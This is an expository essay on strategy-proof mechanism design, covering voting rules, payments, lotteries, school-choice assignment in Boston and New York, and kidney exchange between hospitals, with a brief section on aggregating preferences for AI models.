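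Step 3 shows that Ann cannot leave Ben a menu with only some of the options, because there is always some ranking that she would want to lie about. Under serial dictatorship, however, student 1 can take A and leave student 2 a choice between the two remaining matchings. Student 1 doesn't mind which one student 2 picks, so this choice gives her no reason to lie.

Strategy-proofness here depends on students not caring where the others go. If student 1 would give up her favourite school to be with a friend who chooses after her, her best choice may depend on what the friend will choose. The usual proofs for school choice do not cover such preferences.

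### Choices along a single scale

Some shared decisions avoid the theorem because voters' preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose five parents are choosing when school should start. Each parent has a favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call these preferences single-peaked, and the favourite time is the voter's peak.

The parents' peaks are 8:00, 8:15, 8:30, 9:00 and 9:30, and the school adopts the median, 8:30. The parent who wants 9:30 cannot move the start time closer to her peak by misreporting. Any report of 8:30 or later leaves the median at 8:30, and any earlier report makes it earlier. Given the other four reports, her menu runs from 8:15 to 8:30, and the median rule gives her the latest time on it.

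An average is easier to manipulate. The honest reports average 8:39, and the same parent could move the average to 8:57 by claiming to want 11:00.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which voters report only their peaks. He showed that if such a rule is strategy-proof, treats all voters alike and never picks an option when everyone would prefer another, it must add some fixed ballots to the real ones and take the median of them all. Economists call the fixed ballots phantom voters.

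The designer's placement of the phantoms determines how much agreement a change requires. With five parents, two phantoms at the earliest possible time and two at the latest cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. Four phantoms at 8:30 keep the start at 8:30 unless all five parents want to move it in the same direction. Both versions are strategy-proof, so the designer must choose between them on other grounds.

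Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line, so the options need not form a continuous scale. These versions would cover a school that can choose only among a few times that suit the buses.

Decisions on several scales at once are harder. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its analysis to several scales if preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one scale does not depend on the outcome on another. The school can then take a separate median for each scale. But a parent might accept an early start only if the school day were shorter. Kim Border and J. S. Jordan proved in 1983 that if voters' preferences may interact even slightly in this way, any strategy-proof rule that respects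 a unanimous first choice is dictatorial.

### Payments

Money can discourage exaggeration in a vote, as it does in an auction. Suppose each board member states how much each of three sites is worth to them, in thousands of dollars.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 10 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each member for the loss her participation causes the others. Here it picks option b. Without member 1, it would have picked option c, which is worth 10 to the other two members. Option b is worth 8 to them, so she pays the difference of 2. She could make option a win by exaggerating its value to her, but she would then have to pay 10 for something worth 9 to her.

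For member 1, every option $x$ has a price

$$p_1(x) = \max_y \sum_{j \neq 1} v_j(y) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq 1} v_j(x),$$

where $v_j(x)$ is the value that member $j$ reports for $x$. This price depends only on the other members' reports. Her menu is therefore a list of options with prices attached, and the mechanism always picks the one that leaves her with the greatest value after paying. Gonczarowski and colleagues describe the second-price auction in the same way. The highest bid from anyone else sets a bidder's price, and she wins if she has bid more than that.

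The method works only if preferences are quasi-linear, as Córdoba and Hammond note in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (1998). Roughly, a dollar must be worth the same to a person whatever the group decides and however much she has already paid. The method also gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more. And the board cannot simply hand the money back to the members who paid it, because that would restore the incentive to exaggerate. This last problem is less serious in large groups. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that the expected total payment approaches zero as the number of participants grows (cited in Córdoba and Hammond 1998).

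### Lotteries

A group can also let chance decide part of the outcome. The simplest such rule draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case she wants her true favourite at the top.

Another lottery turns the Borda count into a strategy-proof rule. It draws one board member and two sites at random, and adopts whichever of the two sites she ranked higher. Each site's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score. If the members are honest, a, b, c and d win with probabilities of 3/18, 6/18, 7/18 and 2/18. The lie that helped member 1 earlier would now move a probability of 1/18 from a to b, and another 1/18 from c to d. She dislikes both changes, so she has no reason to lie.

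Gibbard proved in 1977 that few other possibilities exist. Every strategy-proof lottery is a random mixture of rules that use only one voter's ballot and rules that can produce only two outcomes (*Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, 2014). Here, a voter judges a lottery by her expected utility, which is the average value she places on the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the lottery must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another, the only remaining rule is to choose a dictator at random, perhaps with unequal chances.

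Both lotteries have serious drawbacks. In the Borda lottery, d wins one time in nine, although every member prefers b to it. Drawing one ballot avoids this, but it gives a voter who disagrees with 99 others a 1 percent chance of deciding for all of them. A compromise that everybody ranks second also can never win.

More voting rules become possible if voters ignore very small gains from lying. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, proved that for any ordinary voting rule, there is a lottery that approximates it and lets nobody gain much by lying. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, their method works if the permitted gain is on the order of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of voters, but Gibbard's impossibility result applies again if the permitted gain must shrink faster than $1/n^2$.

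In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato show how to construct, for any ordinary voting rule, a lottery that gives every voter in a large enough electorate a reason to be honest and almost always picks the same winner as the original rule. Gibbard's theorem applies to electorates of every size, so these lotteries cannot in general be strictly strategy-proof. The reason to be honest must therefore depend partly on what voters expect of each other.

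### Large numbers

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish made large numbers the basis of a general standard in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). Suppose that a participant knows how common each report is in the population, but not what the particular people she faces will report. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for any such population in which every report occurs, the most she can expect to gain by lying falls towards zero as the number of participants grows:

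$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(t_i, r_{-i}))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(r_i', r_{-i}))\big] - \varepsilon \quad \text{once } n \text{ is large enough},$$

for every $\varepsilon > 0$, where the others' reports $r_{-i}$ are independent draws from the population. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, because it allows some gain in small groups and in unlikely situations. But the designer does not need to know which population she faces.

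The standard separates rules under which the incentive to misreport fades as the market grows from rules under which it persists. Consider an auction of many identical items in which every winner pays the same price. A bidder who wants several items may gain by understating her demand, because this could lower the price, but with thousands of bidders she can hardly affect it. If winners instead pay what they bid, each bidder gains by bidding less than the item is worth to her, no matter how many others there are. Immediate acceptance also fails in large markets, because some schools are still popular, and a student who ranks one first and misses out still loses her priority at her second choice.

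Strategy-proofness can require inefficiency even in large groups. Córdoba and Hammond consider people who trade goods with one another. If there are infinitely many traders, nobody can affect the prices, and trading at market-clearing prices is strategy-proof and efficient. For finite groups, however, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson had proved that strategy-proof rules that meet some other reasonable conditions can only let people trade in proportions fixed in advance, and these rules stay inefficient however large the group becomes.

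Córdoba and Hammond therefore settle for a rule that is almost always safe from manipulation. They divide the traders into two groups and set each group's prices using the other group's reports, so no trader can influence the prices she faces. One extra person has to absorb any mismatch between what the groups buy and sell. If the mismatch is more than that person can accept, the design fails and traders may gain by lying, but the probability of this falls to zero as the market grows.

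Large numbers help less in a vote. One ballot among a million rarely changes the result, so a voter can expect to gain almost nothing by lying, but also almost nothing by voting honestly or thinking about her vote at all. A student in a large school district still has good reason to find out which school she likes best, because her own ranking decides which school on her menu she attends.

Having many participants does not protect a mechanism against coordinated groups, because a thousand people who follow the same instructions can have as much influence as one very large participant.

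### One AI policy for everyone, or one for each user

If a developer trains a single AI model on many people's preferences and everybody uses it, the decision resembles a vote. The model could behave in far more than three ways, and people disagree about which is best, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is relevant to how labelers report their preferences. Using the median report could protect a choice along one scale, such as how long answers should be, from manipulation. But preferences about a model's traits are often not separable. For instance, someone may want long answers only if they are accurate.

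A system that adapts to each user is closer to a school assignment. It is easier to design in one respect, because any number of users can have short answers, while a school has a limited number of seats. If the developer offers everyone the same list of styles and gives each user the one she asks for, nobody can gain by asking for a style she does not want.

This guarantee holds only if a user's reports don't change her menu. If a system uses her ratings of today's answers to decide which kinds of answer to offer her tomorrow, she might give a good answer a low rating to get more of something else. The menu test also applies when a neural network computes the menu.

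Users must also not care what the system does for other people. They may well not care whether a stranger gets long or short answers, but still care whether the system helps him write malware. A developer can let each user choose the style of her own answers, but what the system is allowed to do for anyone is still a shared decision.

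## Value choices and their costs in school assignment

A district could use a strategy-proof rule to let the richest families choose first. It would rank families by income and run serial dictatorship in that order. No parent could gain by misreporting their preferences, because serial dictatorship is strategy-proof whether the order is fair or unfair.

Under deferred acceptance, the district makes its value choices before any family submits a list. It decides who has priority at each school, whether that priority covers every seat or only some, in what order the school fills the priority and non-priority seats, and how to break ties. Using deferred acceptance is itself a value choice, because it respects priorities even when this keeps students from getting schools they prefer. Families have no reason to rank schools strategically, so the outcome depends on what they want and what the district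 has decided.

### A swap that two students want

Three students and three one-seat schools are enough to bring priorities into conflict with preferences.

| Student | True ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

Deferred acceptance assigns each student to the school that shares her number. Student 1 first proposes to school 2, while students 2 and 3 propose to school 1, which holds student 3 and rejects student 2. Student 2 then proposes to school 2 and displaces student 1, who proposes to school 1 and displaces student 3. Student 3 proposes to school 2, is rejected again, and goes to school 3.

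Students 1 and 2 now have their second choices, and each holds the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would gain and student 3 would still be at school 3. Economists call a matching efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so this one is inefficient. But student 3 prefers school 1 to her own school, and she has higher priority there than student 2, who would get the seat in the swap. This is justified envy, and a stable matching never contains any.

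Student 3's priority over student 2 does her no good here. She holds the seat at school 1 briefly before losing it to student 1, but her proposal sets off the chain that leaves the other two with their second choices. Someone who sees a priority as a right may still think it wrong to give the seat to a student with a weaker claim. But that right is hard to defend if you care about where the children end up, because it keeps two students out of their favourite schools and gains its holder nothing. In 2010 the economist Onur Kesten proposed a version of deferred acceptance that removes such fruitless proposals. It is efficient, but neither stable nor strategy-proof.

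Top trading cycles makes the swap directly, because students 1 and 2 each have the highest priority at the school the other wants.

### Why the district cannot just add the swap

If a district runs deferred acceptance and then carries out any swaps that hurt nobody, a student can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. Suppose student 1's true ranking is 2, 3, 1. If everyone is honest, deferred acceptance now sends student 1 to school 3, student 2 to school 2 and student 3 to school 1. Student 3 has her first choice, and student 2 would give up school 2 only for school 1, so no harmless swap exists and student 1 gets her second choice. If she instead reports 2, 1, 3, the district sees the market in the table, makes the swap and gives her school 2, her first choice.

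In *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) proved that if a strategy-proof rule sometimes gives a student a better school than deferred acceptance would, it must also sometimes give a student a worse one. Kesten had already proved this for rules that are also efficient.

To prove this, suppose such a rule existed and, in some market, gave a student school X where deferred acceptance gave her something worse. Now suppose she lists only X.

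1. Deferred acceptance must leave her without a place. Otherwise she could have gained by shortening her list, and deferred acceptance is strategy-proof.
2. The improved rule must leave her without a place too. It places everyone whom deferred acceptance places, so if it also placed her, it would have to use a seat that deferred acceptance left empty. But a stable matching has no empty seat that an eligible student would prefer to what she has.
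3. A student who truly wants only X therefore gets nothing from the improved rule if she is honest. If she submits the first student's longer list, she gets X.

Top trading cycles is strategy-proof and efficient, but some students can do worse under it than under deferred acceptance. When student 1's true ranking of the schools is 2, 3, 1, she still trades with student 2 under top trading cycles. Student 3 then ends up at school 3, her last choice, while deferred acceptance would have given her school 1, her first.

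### What the conflict costs in practice

The size of this loss depends on what families want. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who had helped New York City redesign its high school match in 2003, measured the loss using the lists that students submitted for 2006–07. They averaged the results over 250 lottery draws.

Ties account for part of the loss, because deferred acceptance treats the lottery number that breaks a tie as if it were a real priority. Suppose school 1 in the example above had no reason to favour any student and ranked them by lottery. The swap would then violate no real priority, but deferred acceptance would still prevent it.

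| | New York, ninth grade | Boston, kindergarten |
|---|---|---|
| Students who could get a better school without violating a real priority | 1,488 (1.9%) | 6.5 (0.2%) |
| Further students who could get a better school if the district ignored priorities | 4,297 (5.5%) | 0.3 (0.01%) |

None of these gains would worsen another student's assignment. The first row shows the gains given up for strategy-proofness, since a rule that captured them would give students a reason to lie about their preferences. The second row shows the gains given up for stability. To capture them, New York would have had to accept a matching in which about 34,900 students, eight for every student who gained, could complain that a school they preferred had admitted someone with a weaker claim.

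New York also had a practical reason to avoid such complaints. Many of its schools rank applicants themselves, and a school and a student who prefer each other can make a private arrangement after the match. Under the old system, the deputy chancellor said, a school that planned to take 100 new students might declare only 40 seats and fill the other 60 outside the process. Boston's schools do not rank anyone, so the case for stability there rests on fairness to the students with priority. Stability also required almost no sacrifice in Boston. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute the difference between the cities mainly to geography, transport and the younger age of Boston's applicants.

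The New York figures assume that students would submit the same lists under a rule that made the swaps. Student 1's lie shows why they might not, so 1,488 is the gain if students stay honest, not a forecast. The economists could estimate this gain only because the existing rule gave most students no reason to lie, and they admitted they were much less sure how to measure what would be lost by giving up that property.

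Continuity is another value that can conflict with strategy-proofness. Moving a child to a new school after her classmates have settled can harm her, but late arrivals and added seats can lead to a second round of assignment. *Stability-Preserving, Time-Efficient Mechanisms for School Choice in Two Rounds* (Gajulapalli, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents second-round rules that keep the matching stable while moving none of the students who already have places, or as few as possible. Only one of the paper's four settings has a strategy-proof rule.

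### One lottery number or many

A district that breaks ties by lottery can give each student one number for all schools or a separate number at each school. Both versions are strategy-proof. Officials in New York thought separate numbers were fairer, and economists persuaded them to use a single number only after running both versions on the lists students had actually submitted. In the 2006–07 data, a single number gave about 2,260 more students their first choice but left about 190 more without any place.

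Separate lottery numbers for each school waste first choices because two students can each win a place at the school the other prefers. A single number for all schools makes this less common, but a student who draws a bad number is then stuck with it everywhere. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, estimated the effect of a student's draw in New York's 2024–25 admissions. Among the luckiest tenth of students, 72 percent got their first choice and 1.5 percent got no place, compared with 13 percent and 44 percent among the unluckiest tenth.

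In Chile, where each student has several lottery numbers, the share of students getting their first choice differed by only 16 percentage points between the luckiest and unluckiest tenths. This comparison is rough because the researchers ranked students by their best draw among their top five choices. Switching Chile to a single number per student would raise the overall share getting their first choice from 53.9 to 56.1 percent, but leave another 0.4 percent of students without a place. On average, a single number does slightly better, and the main objection to it is that it concentrates bad luck on the same children.

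The same researchers simulated a requirement that New York students rank at least 15 programmes. About 4,450 more students would get a place, but about 4,300 fewer would get one of their top three choices. Many unlucky students would gain a place, but in the unluckiest tenth, the share with a top-three choice would fall from 33 to 19 percent.

These New York results come from simulated lists, because the city publishes only totals. The simulated share of top-three placements differed from each district's actual share by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The simulation also assumes that students would fill the extra lines with the programmes they like next best. Families without the time to research 15 programmes might guess, and would then do worse than in the simulation.

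Recent reforms in New York and Chile have changed details around the assignment rule but not the rule itself. New York has removed its limit of 12 programmes per list, shows families their lottery numbers, and offers an official tool that predicts their chances. Without the limit, a student who knows her lottery number is bad can still list every popular school without reducing her chances at other schools. Chile's 2026 reform replaces random draws with numbers that a fixed formula computes from the student's ID and the programme's code, so the same pair always produces the same number.

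### Boston's walk zones

Boston stopped using race to assign students in 1999. Some residents then wanted a return to neighbourhood schools, and others wanted to protect families' freedom to choose schools elsewhere. Until then, students who lived within a school's walk zone had priority for all its seats. As a compromise, the school committee limited that priority to half the seats and opened the other half to everyone on equal terms.

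Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) analyzed applications from 2009 to 2012 in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* and found that the compromise had almost no effect. In the main entry grade for four-year-olds, abolishing the walk-zone priority would have changed the assignments of only 3 percent of applicants, compared with 19 percent if the priority had been extended to every seat.

The cause was the order in which schools filled their seats. Suppose a school has 50 reserved seats and 50 open ones, and 100 students apply from the walk zone and 100 from outside it. If the school fills the reserved seats first, those seats go to the 50 walk-zone students with the best lottery numbers. The other 50 walk-zone students, who have the worst numbers in their group, then compete for the open seats with 100 outsiders whose numbers span the full range. The outsiders win nearly all of the open seats,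 so each group ends up with about 50 seats, as it would in a lottery with no reserve.

If the school fills the open seats first, each group wins about 25 of them. Walk-zone students then take all 50 reserved seats, for a total of about 75.

Dur and colleagues ran several orders on the real applications, keeping the lists and lottery numbers the same:

| Policy | Applicants who get a school in their walk zone |
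|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, reserved seats first | 46.6% |
| Half reserved, open seats in the middle | 50.7% |
| Half reserved, open seats first | 54.8% |
| Walk-zone priority for every seat | 57.4% |

Boston's actual procedure, a slight variation on the second row, produced 47.2 percent. Changing the order of processing could shift the result by almost three-quarters of the distance between no priority and full priority. It changed which students got their top choices but hardly changed how many did. *Reserve Design*, a later paper by the same economists (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), states the general result that filling a school's reserved seats later, or reserving more of them, never reduces the number of students from the favoured group at that school. Either change can reduce their number across the city, because students who lose places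 at that school may displace others from their own neighbourhood schools.

Nobody had gamed the reserve. The rule was strategy-proof throughout these years.

In 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino called for more children to attend schools near their homes. Half the seats already favoured children who lived nearby, so few people could see why this was necessary. After the economists showed their findings to the mayor's advisory committee, the department proposed the middle order in the table. Some supporters of choice fought to keep the old order. A regional planning council argued that any further advantage for walk-zone students would most hurt Black and Hispanic students, who depended more on schools outside their walk zones. Dur and colleagues add that the 50–50 split was useful to the more sophisticated supporters of choice because it looked like a concession but required them to give up almost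 nothing.

The superintendent, Carol Johnson, concluded that the priority misled people about how the system worked, and in March 2013 the district abolished it for elementary and middle schools. Location still mattered under the new plan, which used each family's address to decide which schools the family could rank.

Such misunderstandings also occur outside Boston. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) surveyed 1,013 people in the United States about policies of this kind. They found that misunderstanding was widespread and could lead people to support policies that poorly served their own aims.

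### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking shows that a student prefers school A to school B, but not by how much. Suppose three students all rank A first, B second and C last, each school has one seat, and nobody has priority. Students 1 and 2 value the schools at 9, 1 and 0, and student 3 values them at 6, 4 and 0. Under deferred acceptance, everyone ranks honestly and a lottery decides, so each student has a one-in-three chance of each school and an expected value of 3.3.

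Under immediate acceptance, student 3 does better by ranking B first. She is then certain to get B, which she values at 4. The other two have equal chances of getting A, and each has an expected value of 4.5. Every student does better by her own standards, because student 3's false ranking shows that she minds losing A less than the others do.

Abdulkadiroğlu developed this objection with Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda in work published in 2011. They showed that immediate acceptance can be better for students than deferred acceptance if the two are compared before anyone knows the lottery result. Featherstone and Niederle, in *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, add that honesty can even be an equilibrium under immediate acceptance if families know only their own preferences and their situations are alike.

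But the gain depends on accurate guesses. If student 3 wrongly thinks that A is easy to get, she ranks it first and loses the advantage. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed families choosing schools in a system that rewarded strategy. The families' beliefs about their chances were often wrong, and these beliefs predicted the lists they submitted. The district cannot tell from a list whether a family that avoids a popular school cares little about it or has misjudged the odds. The thousands of wasted second choices in Boston's records suggest that such mistakes are common.

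A district could also ask students separately how strongly they want a school. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda proposed a way to do this that improves students' expected outcomes without giving them a reason to misreport their rankings. The district might use the answers only to break ties, for example. This seems a better answer to the objection than returning to immediate acceptance, which collects the same information by putting families who rank honestly at a disadvantage.

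Officials also use rankings for purposes that the proof of strategy-proofness does not cover. New York has closed schools that were unpopular in the submitted rankings. A parent who wants to save her local school may therefore rank it above a school she prefers for her child. The proof guarantees only that she cannot get her child a better placement by misreporting her preferences.

### Who decides what is fair

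The philosophical objection to this approach is that economists may replace a community's idea of justice with one that suits their methods. Hitzig (2019) makes this argument in *The normative gap*, using Boston's redesign as her case study. She draws on political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which asks what a just society would look like, and non-ideal theory, which starts from the injustices of the present one. In her view, a mechanism can put an elaborate ideal theory into practice without anyone having chosen it, and the designers' objectives can then differ from the policymakers' goals. She also warns that mechanism design can serve as a "technology of depoliticization", because people may find it harder to criticise a policy on moral grounds once it has become a technical matter.

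The term "justified envy" illustrates her concern, because envy counts as justified only when a priority supports it. A parent who thinks that walk-zone priority keeps Boston's schools segregated objects to the priority itself, and a stable matching does not address that objection. Dur and colleagues acknowledge that early research on school choice took priorities as given, and they leave open whether Boston should have had a walk-zone priority at all.

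Boston's reserve partly supports Hitzig's argument, since a detail that nobody had debated cancelled a public compromise for 13 years. But the economists' analysis exposed the problem and gave both sides something definite to argue about, which counts against her argument. An obscure procedure took the decision out of politics, and a district that assigned students by hand could have had such a procedure too.

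*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) replies that designers can take their goals from the institution they work for. They should study its history to learn what it is trying to achieve, change only what stands in the way, and help policymakers state their aims precisely. Those aims can include principles about more than how desirable the outcomes are, such as respecting a claim even when it brings its holder no benefit, as with student 3's priority at school 1. The framework serves only goals that an institution can discuss in public, which would rule out keeping a reserve for the sake of looking like a concession.

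This answers the charge that economists must impose their own values, but it is less useful to someone who objects to the institution's values. The book concedes that a designer who keeps as much of the existing system as possible may also keep its faults. In Boston, such a designer could have made the 50–50 split work as the school committee intended in 1999, but would have left the city to decide whether children who live near a good school should have a better claim to it.

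## What patients and hospitals can hide in kidney exchange

A kidney patient has less to misreport than a family choosing a school, because a laboratory can test which donors' kidneys her body would accept. But her hospital is usually the one that tells the exchange about her and her donor, and a hospital can sometimes do better for its own patients by not reporting some of them.

### Pairs, arrows, cycles and chains

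Kidney exchange software works on a compatibility graph, in which each point is a patient and her willing but incompatible donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. Blood type rules out many arrows. A type O donor can give to a patient of any type, but a type O patient can receive only from a type O donor. A patient's antibodies against a donor's tissue can also rule out an arrow, and doctors call her highly sensitised if she has antibodies against most donors.

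A closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, is a possible swap. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at once, because a donor might otherwise back out after her own patient had received a kidney. US law probably would not let her sign a binding promise, according to *Pairwise kidney exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2005). Even a swap between two pairs takes four surgical teams, so exchanges usually allow at most three pairs in a cycle.

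A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to the patient in one pair and wants nothing in return. That pair's donor then gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. No pair gives a kidney before it receives one, so the operations can take place months apart. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (Blum and Gölz, 2021) mentions a chain that had led to 114 transplants by February 2021 and was still growing.

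Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, state the exchange's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max \sum_{c} w_c x_c \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \,\ni\, v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v.$$

Here $c$ runs over all cycles and chains within the length limit, and $x_c$ is 1 if the exchange carries out $c$ and 0 if not. The condition is that no pair takes part twice. If all transplants count equally, $w_c$ is the number of transplants in $c$, but most exchanges use weights that a committee sets to favour certain patients.

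Suppose donor 1 can give to patients 3 and 4, donor 2 to patient 1, donor 3 to patient 2, and donor 4 to patient 1. Pairs 1 and 4 can swap kidneys, for two transplants. Alternatively, donor 1 can give to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 2, and donor 2 to patient 1, for three transplants. Donor 1 has only one kidney to give, so the exchange can arrange only one of these two options.

### Why patients can disclose everything

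In kidney exchange, lab tests determine most of the compatibility graph, whereas no test shows which school a child really prefers. The American surgeons who advised Roth and his co-authors also thought that compatible kidneys from healthy living donors were all about equally good. If so, a patient has no ranking to report.

A patient whose brother and husband are both willing to donate can choose to mention only one of them. She can also refuse a compatible kidney without giving a reason. But she cannot fake compatibility, just as an AI system cannot fake a capability it lacks.

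A badly designed rule could punish openness, for example by moving a patient down the list because a second donor makes her look easy to match. Roth and colleagues showed that a priority rule for two-way swaps avoids this. The rule works as follows:

1. Put the patients in a fixed order of priority, and start with every possible combination of two-way swaps.
2. If any of these combinations includes the first patient, discard all those that don't.
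3. Do the same for the second patient, using the combinations that remain, and continue down the list.

Suppose a patient discloses everything and the rule still leaves her out. Hiding a donor or refusing a kidney would only have removed combinations that include her. The chosen combination does not include her, so it would still have been available and still have been the best, and she would still have received no kidney.

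With two-way swaps, the rule also achieves the largest possible number of transplants, because including a high-priority patient never displaces more than one lower-priority patient. This does not always hold when longer cycles are allowed. If patient 4 has top priority in the example above, the rule selects the two-way swap instead of the three-transplant cycle.

The theorem shows only that the rule adds no new reason to hide anything. A family may have reasons of its own, such as wanting a sister to donate only if a parent cannot. The theorem also assumes that all compatible kidneys are equally good, which many European doctors already disputed in 2005. The National Kidney Registry, a large US exchange platform, advises hospitals in its *Kidney Matching Tips* to be selective for patients who already have a compatible donor and want a closer match. These patients have preferences to report,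 so the theorem does not cover them.

### A hospital with easy pairs

The argument for patients does not extend to hospitals. A patient whom the rule leaves out gains nothing by removing combinations that include her, but a hospital can gain by hiding some of its patients. It may have three patients in the chosen combination and one outside it. By hiding two of the three, it can force the exchange to choose a different combination that includes the fourth, and then arrange a swap between the two hidden patient-donor pairs itself.

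*Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with seven pairs from two hospitals, here called East and West. Each pair can swap only with the pairs next to it in the table.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | East | West | West | East | East | East | West |

Seven is an odd number, so at most three swaps are possible and at least one pair goes unmatched. Suppose the exchange always makes as many swaps as it can. If the unmatched pair belongs to East, East can hide pairs 5 and 6 and swap them internally. The exchange then matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and all four of East's patients get kidneys. If the unmatched pair belongs to West, West can hide pairs 2 and 3 and swap them internally. The exchange then matches 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and all three of West's patients get kidneys.

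If only one hospital does this, there are still six transplants and the other hospital bears the loss. If both do it, the exchange has only pairs 1, 4 and 7, which cannot swap with each other, and the total falls to four.

No rule that always makes the most swaps is strategy-proof for hospitals. This includes the priority rule for two-way swaps, which is strategy-proof for every patient, but a hospital can game it by choosing which patients to register. New York's high schools gamed their match in a similar way by hiding seats from it.

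The example also shows that a strategy-proof rule that does not use chance must sometimes make no more than half of the possible swaps. Suppose such a rule leaves out one of East's pairs when both hospitals register everyone, so that East gets at most three transplants. In a smaller market with only pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, two swaps are possible. If the rule made both, East could hide pairs 5 and 6 in the larger market and get four transplants. To prevent this, the rule must make at most one swap in the smaller market. The same argument applies to a rule that leaves out one of West's pairs, except that West hides pairs 2 and 3.

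Ashlagi and colleagues state that no strategy-proof rule that uses chance can guarantee more than three-quarters of the maximum on average, but their proof overlooks one possibility. Suppose East has an even chance of losing out, so that honesty gets it 3.5 transplants on average. In the smaller market, the rule could make both swaps three times in four and otherwise match only pairs 2 and 3, which gives East nothing. East would then also average 3.5 transplants by hiding pairs 5 and 6, so it has no reason to hide them. This rule averages 1.75 of two possible swaps, so the proof shows only that a strategy-proof rule must sometimes lose at least an eighth of the maximum.

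### The Mix-and-Match mechanism

The mechanism that Ashlagi and colleagues propose removes the temptation by guaranteeing each hospital as many in-house swaps as it could make alone. It has three steps:

1. Toss a coin for each hospital to put it in one of two groups.
2. Rule out swaps between different hospitals in the same group.
3. Consider only the combinations that include as many in-house swaps as possible for every hospital. Choose the one with the most swaps overall, and break ties by a fixed order of hospitals.

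Suppose East and West are in different groups. The rule must match 2 with 3 and must make one in-house swap for East, either 4 with 5 or 5 with 6. It selects 4 with 5 because this lets 6 swap with 7. Pair 1 gets no transplant, and East gets three in total. If East hides pairs 5 and 6, the rule still matches 2 with 3, which leaves 1 and 4 with no partners. East then gets only the two transplants it can do in-house.

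To prove that a hospital never gains by hiding pairs, Ashlagi and colleagues compare the swaps made when it registers every pair with those made when it hides some. The swaps that differ form paths, in which swaps from the two cases alternate. If hiding leaves the hospital with fewer in-house swaps on a path, it loses at least two transplants. In return it can gain at most two swaps with other hospitals, one towards each end of the path, and each of these helps only one of its patients. Anywhere else on the path, each outside swap it gains comes with one that it loses. If the number of in-house swaps stays the same, the hospital cannot gain either, because the rule already makes as many swaps overall as it can and breaks ties in a fixed order.

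The coin tosses matter when there are three or more hospitals. Without the groups, a path could leave one hospital, pass through two others and return, so that the first hospital gains a swap at both the departure and the return. With two groups, the path has to alternate between them, which prevents this. Fixing the groups in advance would also be safe, but if the only possible swap were between two hospitals in the same group, there would be no transplants.

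On average, the mechanism achieves at least half the maximum number of swaps. The groups rule out half of the outside swaps, and an in-house swap can replace two outside swaps, but these losses overlap and so don't reduce the total to a quarter. Two outside swaps that each have a 50 percent chance of being allowed are worth one swap on average, so replacing them with one certain in-house swap causes no further loss on average.

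Ashlagi and colleagues doubt that exchanges would accept this mechanism, because its guarantee allows for losing half the transplants and doctors would have to refuse swaps with about half of all other hospitals based on a coin toss. But they guess that the typical loss in a large market would be only a few percent.

The mechanism also covers only two-way swaps. In a chain, a hospital can also cheat by accepting a kidney for one of its patients and then giving that patient's donor's kidney to another of its own patients instead of the next hospital's. Blum and Gölz prove that in the worst case, no mechanism can even approximately prevent such manipulation and still produce chains of nearly the greatest possible length. They get a better result by assuming a few random compatibilities between hospitals. Their mechanism picks long chains within each hospital, mostly without regard to its links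 with others, and then joins them. A hospital can gain only a negligible share by hiding pairs or diverting the chain. However, the guarantee on chain length is only relative to chains that stay within each hospital for a certain number of steps on average.

### What American hospitals did

Nobody has a record of the pairs that hospitals withheld, so Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) studied completed transplants in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*. They found that 62 percent of US exchange transplants between 2008 and 2014 took place within a single hospital, without using any of the three big national platforms.

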